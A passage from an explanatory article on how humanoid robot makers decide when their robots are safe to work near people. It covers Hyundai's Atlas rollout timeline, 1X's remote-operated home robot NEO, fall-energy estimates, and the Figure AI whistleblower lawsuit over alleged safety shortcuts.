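| June 2026 | Pilot operations at the training centre |
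| September 2026 | Full opening |
| 2027 | Move to a building about ten times as large |
| 2028 | First factory work, sequencing parts in Georgia |
| 2030 | Parts assembly |

This order makes sense because sequencing doesn't require Atlas to share a space with people. Staff can deliver parts to the edge of a work cell and collect the finished racks from the other side. Assembly, however, often takes place on a line where workers stand a few steps apart. Unless Hyundai builds stations for robots alone, moving to assembly will probably be the harder step for safety, though the public timetable lists it only as a new task.

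The robot's size makes that step more demanding. Atlas has a reach of up to 2.3 metres and can lift 50 kilograms. If it dropped that load from 1.2 metres, stopping the robot would not keep the load from hitting the floor with about 590 joules of energy. That is nearly as much as the bin robot releases when it falls.

Neither Lee nor IT之家 reports any criteria for moving from the centre to the factory, such as a maximum fall rate or a required stopping distance. Hyundai may well have internal criteria, since Boston Dynamics tested Spot's learned walking policy on a large fleet before it released the update. Without knowing the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a 2028 start would reflect Atlas's readiness or only the schedule.

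The centre could gather plenty of evidence by the start of 2028. Twenty robots running 16 hours a day would log about 146,000 hours in the 15 months after its opening. Hours under remote control wouldn't count towards the learned policy's record, because a person was making many of the decisions. Even a clean record over all 146,000 hours wouldn't rule out many injuries in a fleet of 25,000 robots, which would work about that many hours in a single day if each ran for six.

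Atlas may also appear elsewhere before 2028. Boston Dynamics is talking to customers in aerospace, semiconductors, logistics and other industries. In November 2026, The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported that the robot would begin field testing at a global semiconductor plant. The headline calls Atlas "deployed" there, but a field test and a deployment can involve very different amounts of contact with workers.

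Hyundai is both Atlas's owner and its first customer, so no independent buyer can send the robot back. But if Atlas hurts someone on Hyundai's production line, the group can't pass the consequences to a customer, so it has good reason to test the robot thoroughly before letting people near it. Hyundai is also planning a US factory that could make 30,000 robots a year, and an idle factory of that size would create strong pressure to find work for the robots.

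Workers may also gain some influence. The union at Kia has demanded a dedicated body to protect labour rights as automation spreads, according to IT之家. Hyundai's vice chairman has responded to fears about jobs by saying people will still have to run, train and maintain the robots. If the body is created, the union could also ask to see stopping tests and fall records before Atlas works near its members.

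### Starting in homes

The humanoid maker 1X did almost the opposite. In October 2025, it opened orders for NEO, a home robot that weighs about 30 kilograms. A remote operator can take over when NEO can't do a chore by itself. 1X argues that a light, soft robot is safer around people, and that a home robot needs to learn from the variety of real homes.

The argument about weight has some merit. If NEO's centre of mass fell 0.8 metres, it would release about 235 joules, less than a fifth of the figure for Digit 5. But that is as much energy as a 20-kilogram box dropped from 1.2 metres, and it could badly injure a toddler, a risk that a warehouse can avoid by keeping toddlers out.

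A remote operator can help with judgement, for example by recognising that there is a cat in a pile of clothes on the floor. The operator can't balance the robot, because walking needs corrections within a few milliseconds. The operator also can't prevent every collision. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 45 centimetres before it receives the command to stop.

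Attackers could also exploit the remote connection. Shelton told the Senate that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that let someone take it over remotely. That robot had just gone on sale in the US for less than $20,000. Shelton chairs a competing firm, but any home robot that accepts remote commands needs protection against this kind of attack.

1X, Agility and Boston Dynamics were taking large numbers of advance orders by October 2026, according to Koetsier. Humanoids that work without cages were due within 18 months, but the safety rules for them were far from ready. The rules are even further behind for homes, which the draft standard for balancing robots doesn't cover.

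Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit told Koetsier that homes are difficult for robots because of children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass argues that a firm earns trust by showing that it learns from every failure and unexpected situation. By this measure, humanoid makers are about ten years behind driverless car firms, which spent billions building systems for such learning. iMerit has a commercial interest in firms collecting more data, but the comparison is still useful because driverless cars also had to drive among the public before their makers could find the rarest problems.

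Agility plans to enter homes last, and expects to need much more advanced technology and much more evidence there. Shelton calls starting in controlled environments "the fastest and most responsible path". The weakness in this view is that years of work among trained adults won't do much to prepare a robot for a crawling baby. A firm following Agility's route will eventually have to put a robot in a home for the first time too, though by then it should at least know that the robot stops reliably and seldom falls.

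Consent also differs between the two routes. A person who buys a home robot has chosen to live with it and can switch it off, while a warehouse worker usually has no say in what the employer buys. But the buyer's children and visitors haven't chosen the robot either, and they have no safety manager to complain to.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. He claims that Figure dismissed several safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it abruptly fired him days after he raised concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

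The lawsuit alleges that Figure's robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*. It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door, according to VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired*.

Other allegations concern Figure's own test areas. Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, summarises claims that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, and that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. Figure also allegedly dropped a certification for its emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

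Gruendel's allegation most relevant to gates is that a safety plan was "gutted" in the same month that Figure closed a funding round. He says he had presented the plan to two potential investors, who then put money into the company. The round valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024, according to MEXC.

MEXC reports that Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the claims as of December 2026. The complaint gives only one side of the dispute and was written to persuade.

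Documents could confirm or refute several of the claims. Impact tests normally produce measurements, a damaged door can be photographed, and versions of a safety plan can be compared. But the parties could settle before a court examines this evidence. Even a verdict would mainly decide whether Figure dismissed Gruendel in retaliation or on fair grounds, and a jury could reach either finding regardless of whether his concerns were correct or exaggerated.

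The alleged sequence also points to a weakness that any firm could have. Investors can make safety a condition of their money, but once they have paid, they can't enforce it unless the contract lets them object when the firm changes the plan. Agility's main customer appears to be in a stronger position, because its order still depends on what the robot can do.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

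| Firm | Who decides | Evidence or protection described in public | Figures in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility | The company, and customers through their contracts | Work behind barriers, an independent safety controller, person detection | Hours, sites, bins moved, finances |
| Hyundai and Boston Dynamics | The group that owns both the robot maker and the factories | Training in an imitation of a production site | Dates, tasks, planned number of robots |
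| 1X | The company, and the householder who buys the robot | Low weight, remote operators | Weight |
| Figure AI | Senior executives, according to the lawsuit | A safety plan whose fate is in dispute | Claims about impact force, which the company denies |

Everyone in the second column either sells the robot or wants to use it. This is common for industrial machines, and it works reasonably well when a mature standard specifies what both sides should check. Humanoids don't have such a standard yet, so a buyer has to know which questions to ask. Amazon and Toyota can probably do this, but a family or a small warehouse probably can't.

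An outside assessor would help, but only if the firm gave it the results of failed tests as well as successful ones. Firms have little reason to publish their failures when rivals don't. If Agility announced that Digit 5 had fallen 40 times in a month of trials, a rival that published nothing would look safer, even if its robots fell more often. A shared reporting rule, perhaps written into customers' contracts, would remove that disadvantage.

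The early-access period in 2027 would be a good time to start. Before the first Digit 5 works without a barrier, Agility could tell each customer the robot's longest stopping distance with a full load, how many mannequins it failed to detect, and how many times it fell per thousand hours. Customers could then add their own counts from the warehouse floor, including times when someone had to jump out of the way.
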